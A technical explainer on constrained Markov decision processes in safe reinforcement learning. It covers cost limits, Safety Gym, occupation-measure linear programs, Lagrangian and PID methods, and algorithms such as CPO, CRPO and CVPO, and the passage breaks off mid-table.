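# Constrained Markov decision processes, rare failures and learned time-to-failure representations in reinforcement learning

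## Rewards, costs and limits: what a constrained Markov decision process is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward. Most of its successes, from board games to walking robots, came from simulators, where mistakes harm nobody. Mistakes by a robot arm in a factory or a car on a public road can injure people, and safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that deals with such cases. Its usual approach adds a second signal, the cost, which records unsafe events. The designer then sets a limit on the average total cost per episode. This model is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it the de facto standard for describing which policies satisfy a set of constraints.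 Much of the argument over the model is about its use of an average.

### Reinforcement learning without constraints

Suppose a small robot carries parcels across a warehouse. At every step the robot is in some *state*, which includes its position and speed and the positions of nearby shelves and people. It takes an *action*, such as turning left or speeding up. This leads to a new state, partly by chance, because wheels slip and people walk about. The robot also receives a number called the *reward*, which is high when a parcel gets closer to its destination. This process repeats until the task ends or time runs out, and the whole sequence from the starting state is called an *episode*.

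A Markov decision process (MDP) is the mathematical description of this loop. It rests on the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so that earlier history matters only if the current state already records it. In the notation that Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) use in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, an MDP is a tuple

$$\langle S, A, T, R, d, \gamma \rangle$$

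where $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that move. $d(s)$ is the probability that an episode starts in state $s$. The last item, $\gamma$, is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step shrinks the weight of a reward.

The agent learns a *policy* $\pi$, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies, we score each episode by its *return*, the sum of its rewards with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step and about 0.35 after ten. This discounting favours earlier rewards and keeps the sum finite when an episode has no fixed end.

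One policy can produce a good episode and then a bad one, because the starting state and the world's responses involve chance, and often the policy does too. The score of a policy is therefore its expected return, an average over all the episodes it could produce, each weighted by its probability:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^H r_H\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the last step of the episode, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over episodes run under $\pi$. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the same average over only the episodes that start in state $s$. In reinforcement learning the agent does not know $T$, so it estimates these averages from the episodes it runs.

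### Adding a cost and a limit

A CMDP keeps all of this and adds two items to the tuple:

$$\langle S, A, T, R, d, \gamma, C, \beta \rangle$$

$C$ is the cost function. In the version of Mani and colleagues, $C(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ is unsafe and 0 if it is not. $\beta$ is the cost limit, which other papers call the threshold or the budget. A policy's expected cumulative cost has the same form as its expected return, with cost in the place of reward, and the limit applies to that quantity:

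$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots + \gamma^H c_H\right] \le \beta$$

where $c_t = C(s_t)$ is the cost at step $t$.

The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose total cost per episode averages no more than the limit. Policies that meet the limit are called *feasible*. All others are excluded, however much reward they earn.

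Papers define costs differently. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, allow several cost functions, each with its own limit, and let a cost depend on the action and the next state as well as the current state. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use separate discount factors for cost and reward. They list the limit on expected cumulative cost among seven common ways to write a safety constraint and describe it as one of the most popular.

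A short episode makes the sums concrete. Let the discount factor be 0.9 and number the steps from 0. The warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for progress at each of steps 0 to 3 and a reward of 10 for delivering the parcel at step 4. Its return is

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 10 \times 0.6561 = 10$$

At step 3 the robot clips a shelf, which incurs a cost of 1. No other step has a cost, so the discounted cost of the episode is $0.9^3 \times 1 = 0.729$. The robot then runs four more episodes under the same policy.

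| Episode | Steps with a cost of 1 | Discounted cost | Undiscounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.729 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 1.710 | 2 |
| 5 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.488 | 0.6 |

If the cost limit is 0.5, the discounted average of 0.488 is just under it, so the policy appears feasible. However, five episodes give only an estimate of the expected cost, and the average of another five could easily exceed the limit. The fourth episode's cost is more than three times the limit, but this doesn't affect feasibility as long as the expected cost stays within the limit.

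The last column shows how much the result depends on the discount. Without discounting, the same five episodes have an average cost of 0.6 and exceed the same limit. The gap between discounted and undiscounted costs widens in long episodes. At a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 900 has a weight of about 0.0001, so it barely counts toward a discounted limit.

An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state, but adding a cost limit can make it necessary to randomise. Suppose the robot comes to a junction where a short route brings a return of 10 at an expected cost of 1, a long route brings a return of 6 at no cost, and the limit is 0.25. Always taking the short route would exceed the limit. Taking it at random a quarter of the time meets the limit exactly and brings an average return of 7, compared with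 6 for always taking the long route. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, state the general result that with finitely many states and actions and a single constraint, some optimal policy chooses a fixed action in every state except at most one, where it randomises. They also note that the best policy generally depends on the starting state, and that from some starting states no policy may be feasible.

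### From network traffic to collisions

The standard reference for the model is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In its typical problem, a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and minimises one cost while keeping the others within set bounds. Many such problems came from communication networks. Altman's survey *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks that carry voice, video and data together. The controller has to decide whether to admit a new call and how to route it, and each kind of traffic needs its own bounds on delay, loss and throughput.

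In Zadorojniy and Shwartz's example, a transmitter that sends at the highest possible power gets more of its messages through and so keeps delay low, but it also uses more power. The engineer therefore minimises a cost for delay subject to limits on average and peak power. In *Computing average optimal constrained policies in stochastic dynamic programming* (2001), the controller minimises a service cost while keeping the average delay cost under a bound. In *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Singh, Gupta and Shroff apply this older form to reinforcement learning. The agent maximises reward while keeping the running averages of several costs below thresholds that the user picks.

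An average suits that kind of cost because a transmitter that draws too much power in one minute can draw less in the next, which keeps the total the same.

Safety researchers adopted the same mathematics but counted other events as the cost. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) lists constraints on expected quantities as one of four ways to build risk into what an agent optimises. Under the other three, it includes earlier work that weighed return against the probability of entering an error state. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues applied constraints to large neural-network policies for simulated robots. In the experiments of Mani and colleagues, a failure is a robot hand dropping a pen, a car hitting another vehicle, or a walking robot falling over. The formula for $J_C$ is the same one used for power and delay, although a quiet minute does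 not make up for a collision as it does for a burst of transmission.

### Why the cost stays out of the reward

A designer could drop the second signal and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a benchmark of the same name, illustrates the problem with this using a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision.

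For example, suppose a car earns a reward of 10 per trip. Driven fast, it completes three trips an hour and has a collision every ten hours. Driven carefully, it completes two trips an hour and has a collision every hundred hours. With a fine of 50 per collision, fast driving earns a net reward of 25 an hour and careful driving earns 19.5, so an agent that maximises reward learns to drive fast. With a fine of 200, the figures are 10 and 18, so it learns to drive carefully. The switch comes at a fine of about 111. Nobody could know that number beforehand, because it depends on trip times and collision rates that are known only after the agent has learned to drive.

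Ray and colleagues argue that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right penalty in a way that a designer could check before running the algorithm. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and too large a one can prevent the agent from learning anything. With a constraint, the designer states the acceptable collision rate directly, such as one in fifty hours, and the training algorithm adjusts the penalty until the car meets that limit. The designer still has to define the cost function well, because the limit does nothing about any kind of harm the function omits.

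They also object that a fixed penalty does not enforce a safety requirement during training, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy.

### Safety while learning and safety afterwards

García and Fernández's definition of safe reinforcement learning covers constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so safety may be required in training, in deployment or in both. At the start of training, a factory arm learning to assemble widgets may flail at random, as OpenAI points out, and could hit someone nearby. If training takes place entirely in a simulator, the flailing is harmless and only the final policy needs to be safe. If the arm learns on the factory floor, safety matters in every episode. An agent can do well in one phase and badly in the other. For example, a driving agent may crash thousands of times in training and still become an excellent driver.

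The definition of a CMDP sorts policies into feasible and infeasible ones, but it does not specify whether only the agent's final policy should be feasible or also the many policies it runs during training. Achiam and colleagues designed their algorithm to keep every policy during training close to feasible. According to Mani and colleagues, it is typically impossible in deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses neural networks) to guarantee that the agent never runs an infeasible policy during training, and an agent with no prior information is likely to violate the constraints while it explores. Ray and colleagues see a basic limit in standard algorithms that neither model the environment nor store past experience, because these agents must keep encountering unsafe events to keep learning about them. Researchers therefore often report both the cost of the final policy and the total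 cost over training.

### Safety Gym

Safety Gym, the benchmark that Ray and colleagues built around these ideas, became a common testing ground for CMDP algorithms. In each simulated environment, a robot must complete a task in a cluttered space. The benchmark comes with three robots and three tasks. Point moves on a flat plane and has one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. In the Goal task, the robot moves to a marked spot, and a new spot appears each time it arrives. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit, and in Push, it pushes a box to a target. The reward includes a bonus for progress, so the agent gets feedback long before it completes a task.

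Costs come from the clutter in the environment. *Hazards* are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but should not enter. *Vases* are light objects that it should not touch, *pillars* are fixed obstacles, and *gremlins* are moving objects that it must avoid. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. The environments have three difficulty levels: level 0 has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. Across all robots and tasks, this gives nine environments without constraints and eighteen with them. Names such as PointGoal1 give the robot, the task and the level. The layout changes at random at the start of each episode, so an agent cannot rely on a memorised path.

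Each step in which the robot does something unsafe has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. The total cost is therefore the number of unsafe steps, regardless of how serious each one is. A step spent brushing a vase adds as much to the total as a step spent in contact with a gremlin.

In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues leave the cost limit to the human designer. In their experiments, episodes last 1,000 steps, the limit is 25 and costs are undiscounted, so late collisions count as much as early ones. A policy at the limit spends an average of 2.5 percent of its time doing something unsafe. They measure safety during training by the *cost rate*, which is the total cost incurred divided by the number of training steps. A rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode stayed within the limit. Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps, so a run with that rate would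 have incurred a total cost of 250,000. They concede that a run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one, and that a dangerous start can have little effect on the rate of a very long run.

Later work has kept these conventions, with variations. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the Goal and Button tasks of a successor benchmark, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), with the same 1,000 steps and limit of 25, while Mani and colleagues set a limit of 10 on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. *Safety-Gymnasium* also adds tasks in which a robot earns reward for running fast and incurs a cost of 1 at every step above a speed limit. In *CRAX* (2026), some costs increase as the agent goes deeper into a hazard region or rises further above a height limit, and the researcher can loosen or tighten the limit to change the difficulty.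 *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that see through a camera, has both an ordinary cost budget and a setting with a limit of zero, in which a single touch of lava ends the episode.

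## The case for limiting expected cumulative cost

The limit of 25 in Safety Gym applies to an average over episodes, like the limit in any CMDP. One reason to use such a limit is that it helps with planning. Suppose a company's robots make 10,000 deliveries a month, and each failure has a cost of 1. If the expected cost per delivery is at most 0.05, the company should expect at most 500 failures a month, even if failures cluster. An insurer can set a premium on that basis. When an episode ends at its first failure and costs are undiscounted, its total cost is either 0 or 1, so the expected cost equals the probability of failure. A limit of 0.05 then caps that probability at 5 percent.

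Limiting expected cost also has mathematical advantages. Expected cost is a sum over steps, just as expected return is, so an agent can learn to predict cost with the methods it already uses for reward. With finitely many states and actions, finding the best policy within the limit is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. In larger problems, a penalty on each unit of cost can replace the limit, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then train the policy, leaving only the size of the penalty to be set.

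### The constrained problem as a linear program

A policy's expected return depends on its action probabilities in a complicated way, because a different turn at one junction changes which shelves and people the robot meets afterwards. The dependence becomes simple if we describe the policy by how often it leads to each state and action. This description is the policy's *occupation measure*:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

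A visit at step $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$, so $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The sum runs over infinitely many steps, and an episode that ends moves to a final state with no further rewards or costs.

Expected return and expected cost are both linear in these numbers:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a), \qquad J_C(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, C(s)$$

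where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, averaged over the possible next states. If the robot passes a dangerous corner twice as often, that corner adds twice as much to the expected cost.

The designer can therefore search over occupation measures instead of policies. Not every set of numbers will do, because the agent has to reach a state before it can act there. The full program is

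$$\max_{\rho \ge 0} \; \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a} \rho(s',a) = d(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, T(s,a,s') \quad \text{for every state } s'$$

$$\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, C(s) \le \beta$$

The first condition requires that visits to each state $s'$ equal the episodes that start there plus the arrivals from other states. The second is the cost limit. A warehouse with 1,000 states and 5 actions gives 5,000 unknowns, 1,000 balance equations and one constraint for the cost limit. Each additional kind of cost adds another constraint.

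Zadorojniy (2004), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Application to Wireless Communications*, sets out this program (scaled so that the occupation measure sums to 1) along with theorems from Altman's book that justify it. Every policy corresponds to a solution of the balance equations and every solution to a policy, so the program has a feasible solution exactly when the CMDP has a feasible policy. To turn a solution into a policy, divide the visits to each state among the actions:

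$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')}$$

This formula also shows why the agent needs no memory. Even if a policy tracks the cost so far and chooses safer actions as it rises, the formula converts that policy's occupation measure into a *stationary* policy, which uses the same action probabilities every time the agent reaches a given state. The two policies have the same occupation measure, and therefore the same expected return and expected cost. With a fixed time limit, the state must include the step number for this to work.

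### How much randomness the best policy needs

A single constraint requires randomisation in at most one state. More generally, with $K$ constraints, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most $K$ states. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* contains a proof for long-run averages, assuming finitely many states and actions and that every deterministic policy leads to a single recurring set of states. Zadorojniy gives the discounted version.

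If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive unknowns than rows. In the linear program for a constrained Markov decision process, the rows are one balance equation per state plus $K$ limits. Every state that the agent visits needs at least one action with a positive value, which uses up the balance equations and leaves at most $K$ extra actions across all states. With a single limit, there is at most one extra action, so the policy only has to choose randomly between two actions in at most one state.

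The agent can also randomize just once, at the start of the episode. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, proved under mild conditions that a problem with $J$ constraints has an optimal solution that mixes at most $J + 1$ deterministic stationary policies. Their theorem covers undiscounted costs and continuous state spaces. With one constraint, the agent could pick one of two such policies at random and follow it until the episode ends.

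Sometimes the agent doesn't need to choose randomly. For a single constraint on a long-run average, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* also shows that a round-robin policy, which alternates between actions in a regular pattern, is optimal. For example, a robot that should take the short route a quarter of the time could take it on every fourth trip.

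### Replacing the limit with a price

The linear program needs the transition probabilities $T$, which a learning agent does not know, and a list of all states, which a robot with continuous sensor readings does not have. Reinforcement learning therefore usually works with the *Lagrangian*, which turns the limit into a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda \left( J_C(\pi) - \beta \right), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

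The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. For a fixed $\lambda$, the best policy maximises the expected sum of $R - \lambda C$, because the remaining term $\lambda\beta$ is the same for every policy. Finding that policy is an ordinary MDP problem, to which any standard algorithm can be applied.

The *dual function* $g(\lambda) = \max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$ is the best score at a given price. It is never lower than the best feasible return, which we can call $P^\star$. A feasible policy costs no more than $\beta$, so the Lagrangian gives it its full return plus a credit for any unused allowance. The *dual problem* is to find the price that makes this upper bound as low as possible:

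$$D^\star = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; g(\lambda)$$

This search is easier because the dual function is convex, so it has no false minima, and there is only one unknown per constraint, even if the policy is a neural network with millions of parameters. However, $D^\star$ could lie above $P^\star$. The difference is the *duality gap*, and it is often positive for non-convex problems. The CMDP is non-convex when we write it in terms of action probabilities.

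Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is nevertheless zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The theorem covers continuous states and actions and allows any policy, including randomised ones.

Their proof first shows that the best return $P(\beta)$ is a concave function of the cost limit $\beta$. Because the set of occupation measures is convex, averaging the measures of the best policies for two different limits gives the measure of a third policy. Return and cost are linear in the occupation measure, so the third policy's return and cost are the averages of the other two policies' returns and costs. Its cost is therefore within the average of the two limits. The best return at that average limit is then at least the average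 of the best returns at the two original limits, which makes $P(\beta)$ concave. With Slater's condition, concavity implies that the duality gap is zero.

A neural network cannot represent every policy, so some gap may return. Paternain and colleagues bound it by a multiple of $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how closely the network can match an arbitrary policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies the mismatch by 100. They concede that commonly used networks are often not flexible enough for the result, because these networks output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. For example, if there are routes to the left and right of a pillar, a steering policy with a single bell curve cannot split its choices cleanly between them, and a curve centred between the routes makes steering at the pillar the most likely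 choice.

### A worked example with two routes

In this version of the warehouse robot's junction example, the cost stands for failures. Each failure has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.05. The fast route still has an expected return of 10 but fails with probability 0.2. The slow route still has an expected return of 6 and never fails.

Let $p$ be the probability of taking the fast route. The linear program is then

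$$\max_{0 \le p \le 1} \; 10p + 6(1-p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.2p \le 0.05$$

The return rises with $p$, so the limit decides the answer: $p = 0.25$, with an expected return of 7, as before.

The Lagrangian of the same problem is

$$\mathcal{L}(p,\lambda) = 6 + 4p - \lambda(0.2p - 0.05) = 6 + 0.05\lambda + p\,(4 - 0.2\lambda)$$

When $\lambda$ is below 20, the last bracket is positive, so $p = 1$ is best and the dual function is $10 - 0.15\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 20, the bracket is negative, so $p = 0$ is best and the dual function is $6 + 0.05\lambda$. The dual function therefore falls from 10 at $\lambda = 0$ to 7 at $\lambda = 20$, then rises, reaching 8 at $\lambda = 40$. Its minimum of 7 equals the best feasible return, so the duality gap is zero.

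Randomisation closes the duality gap. If the robot always had to take the same route, the best feasible return would be 6 but the dual minimum would still be 7, leaving a gap of 1.

The multiplier is the extra return gained per unit of extra allowance. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 lets the robot take the fast route 30 percent of the time and earn 7.2. The return rises by 0.2 for an extra allowance of 0.01, so the multiplier is 20. A designer can use it to see how much return a stricter limit would lose and decide whether to tighten the limit. Zadorojniy proved a related property for problems with one constraint. When the limit varies within a certain range, the optimal policy changes only its mixing probability in one state. In this example that range runs from 0 to 0.2, and the multiplier stays at 20 throughout.

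A known safe policy also bounds the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which is at most the return that policy gives up divided by its margin below the limit. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this bound in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*. The slow route gives up a return of 1 and has a margin of 0.05, so the bound is $1/0.05 = 20$, which here equals the optimal multiplier.

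### Why the right price does not select the right policy

At a penalty of 20 per failure, the fast route is worth $10 - 20 \times 0.2 = 6$, the same as the slow route. Every mixture of the two then gets the same score, including always taking the fast route, which fails four times as often as the limit permits. Always taking the fast route is best at any lower penalty, and always taking the slow route is best at any higher one, so no fixed penalty makes the 25 percent mixture the only best choice.

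*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem is not limited to toy examples. An unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so whenever the limit forces randomisation, several policies must tie at the optimal Lagrange multiplier. In the paper's three-room example, the agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of the two outer rooms and as much as possible in the middle one. It can do this by tossing a fair coin at every step, but at the optimal multipliers every policy earns the same reward.

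Algorithms that keep adjusting the price get around the tie in an odd way. The usual update raises the price after a violation and lowers it when the policy has cost to spare:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - \beta)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. In the two-route example, each round on the fast route raises the price by $0.15\eta$, and each round on the slow route lowers it by $0.05\eta$. The price hovers around 20 only if there are three slow rounds for each fast one. Over many rounds the robot takes the fast route a quarter of the time, as it should. However, if training stops after any one round, the final policy is either always fast or always slow.

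Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that the running averages satisfy the limits with probability one if the agent keeps updating the Lagrange multipliers, the weights on each constraint, while it operates after training. Their method gives the policy the current multipliers as an extra input, which records how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. In a simulation with four regions that the agent had to visit for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time, all 100 test runs met every requirement.

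The zero-gap theorem establishes that the right Lagrange multiplier exists, but a designer who wants one fixed policy still has to find the right mixture of the policies that tie for best under that multiplier. One option is to store the policies from all rounds and draw one at random for each episode. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call this impractical for policies with many parameters.

### Lagrangian methods and PID control

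Paternain and colleagues analysed an algorithm that trains a new, near-optimal policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier before updating the multiplier. They proved that the algorithm comes close to $P^\star$ within a bounded number of multiplier updates, provided that each trained policy is within a fixed distance of the best policy for that multiplier. In their experiment, an agent in a grid world could reach its goal over a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability. With exact training for each multiplier, the duality gap vanished. With a single rough policy update per multiplier, the gap shrank more slowly and levelled off near zero, but the agent learned to take the safe bridge in both cases.

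Training a policy fully for each value of $\lambda$ takes a lot of compute, so deep reinforcement learning alternates between updating $\lambda$ and updating the policy. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates the average cost. It then adjusts $\lambda$, takes one small policy step that raises $J(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$, and repeats.

Proofs that Lagrangian methods converge to a feasible optimum require the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty, to change much more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the agent may therefore run many infeasible policies before the penalty takes full effect. Even then, the cost tends to swing above and below the limit. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it keeps rising as long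 as the cost is above the limit, even when the cost is already falling. It peaks when the cost returns to the limit, which drives the cost too low. The multiplier then declines until the agent starts to violate the limit again.

Control engineers know this as the behaviour of a badly tuned *integral controller*, one that reacts only to accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues added the other two parts of a standard PID controller: a *proportional* term that reacts to the current error, and a *derivative* term that reacts to its rate of change. Their rule is

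$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\, \partial\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the running total of excesses (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. Each of the three constants sets the strength of one part.

The table follows a made-up sequence of average costs under a limit of 25, with $K_I = 0.01$, $K_P = 0.02$ and $K_D = 0.01$. The cost before the first update was also 15.

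| Update | Average cost | Excess | Price, integral term only | Price, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 45 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 35 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With integral control alone, the Lagrange multiplier responds slowly and is still at its maximum when the cost returns to the limit. A PID controller raises the multiplier sharply as soon as the cost rises and lowers it while the cost is still falling. Both methods end at the same multiplier, because only the integral term remains once the excess cost is zero. Without that term, the controller could settle with the cost constantly above the limit.

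In 2020 this method set a new state of the art on Safety Gym. With the four-legged Doggo robot on the first level of the Button task, cost swung widely under the ordinary multiplier at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and the proportional term damped the swings. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. These results are experimental. Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis for later, so there is no proof that the limit holds during training.

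### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO; Achiam et al., 2017) recalculates the penalty weight on cost at each update instead of adjusting it gradually. It limits how far the policy can change in each update and uses data from the old policy to predict the cost of the new one.

The prediction uses *advantages*. The cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, compared with the policy's usual behaviour there. The reward advantage $A(s,a)$ is the same for reward. From the current policy $\pi_k$, the next policy is the solution of

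$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C(s,a)\right] \le \beta, \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

The averages are over states that the old policy visits and actions that the new policy takes. $\bar{D}_{KL}$ is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones. The *trust region* is the set of policies within $\delta$ of the old policy by this measure, where estimates from the old data should still be reliable.

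For a neural network, even this problem is too hard to solve exactly. An update of the practical algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent runs the current policy and estimates how return and cost would change with each network parameter.
2. It treats both changes as linear and the trust region as an ellipsoid. With one constraint, a formula then gives the best step.
3. It shortens the step, if necessary, until estimates from the data satisfy the constraints.
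4. If no step within the trust region can restore feasibility, the agent ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost fastest.

Achiam and colleagues proved that an exact solution of the trust-region problem has an expected cost of at most

$$\beta + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. This is a guarantee about every update during training, which Lagrangian methods lack, but the bound is loose. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. The practical algorithm also relies on linear approximations and sampled data, which the theorem does not cover. Nor does the theorem guarantee that training will end at the best feasible policy.

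In the 2017 experiments, CPO obeyed the cost limit far better than the bound suggests. In some tasks, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. In others, they collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit. A Lagrangian method usually reached the limit eventually but sometimes overshot it first. In one task with a four-legged ant robot, the Lagrangian method kept the cost close to the limit until the robot learned to run at around iteration 350, when the cost spiked. Results with a fixed penalty in the same task were very sensitive to the penalty coefficient. With a coefficient of 1 the robot incurred huge costs, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn reward.

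Achiam and colleagues also trained a model to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and added that probability to the cost to provide a safety margin. This is an early use of a learned forecast of failure, although they used the forecast in the constraint and did not give it to the agent as an input.

CPO at first outperformed simpler methods, but Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well or better in the Safety Gym comparison by Ray and colleagues.

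### CRPO and CVPO

Constraint-rectified policy optimization, from *CRPO* (2020), does not use a Lagrange multiplier. At each update the agent estimates its expected costs. If all of them are within their limits plus a small tolerance, it takes a step that increases reward. Otherwise it picks a violated constraint and takes a step that reduces that cost. In the two-route example, the probability of the fast route rises to just over 25 percent, and then the agent lowers it again. The probability stays near the right mixture, and no tie between the routes arises because there is no multiplier.

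The convergence guarantee is that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, both the shortfall in reward and the excess over the limit shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates. The version for neural networks has additional error terms that shrink as the network gets wider. Individual policies can still exceed the limit during training, since the algorithm takes a cost-reducing step in response to a violation.

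*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced CVPO, which splits each update into two stages. In the first, the *E-step*, the algorithm works out ideal action probabilities from learned estimates of future reward, $Q_r(s,a)$, and future cost, $Q_c(s,a)$. These probabilities maximise predicted reward subject to the cost limit and a limit on the distance from the current policy. This is a convex problem whose solution has the form

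$$q(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a) - \lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is now a temperature that controls how sharply the agent shifts towards better actions. In the second stage, the *M-step*, the algorithm trains the policy network to imitate these probabilities, as in ordinary supervised learning.

With the exponential, the route probabilities change smoothly with the Lagrange multiplier instead of switching suddenly. If the robot currently picks each route half the time and the temperature is 1, a multiplier of about 25.5 moves it to the correct 25 percent mixture in one E-step. The next update starts from that mixture, and a multiplier of 20 keeps it there, because the routes tie and the formula preserves the current probabilities.

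CVPO has an optimality guarantee for the E-step, a bound on policy improvement for the M-step, and a guarantee that the policy can recover to the feasible region. All three depend on how accurately networks estimate $Q_r$ and $Q_c$. Unlike CPO, CVPO is *off-policy*, so it can reuse data from earlier policies and needs less new experience.

### Primal-dual and off-policy methods in 2026

*Primal-dual* methods update the policy and the Lagrange multiplier on the cost constraint together. Once the policy meets the cost limit, the multiplier starts to fall, and optimizing for reward can push the policy back over the limit. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses this weakness.

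Their method acts only during policy updates. If the learned cost estimate for an action exceeds the limit, the algorithm tries at most a few dozen random variations to look for a nearby action with a lower predicted excess. It then pulls the policy towards any it finds. A second multiplier sets the strength of the pull and, unlike the first, does not fall once the policy is feasible. Liu and colleagues added this method to the standard off-policy algorithms SAC and TD3 and tested the modified versions on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

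The table shows average reward, then average cost, for four of the tasks under a cost limit of 25. SAC-Lag is SAC with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, and SAC-PID uses PID control. HalfCheetah and Walker2d are simulated running robots with a speed limit.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 3,321.7 / 195.3 | 920.5 / 27.1 | 20.6 / 21.3 | 32.6 / 26.9 |
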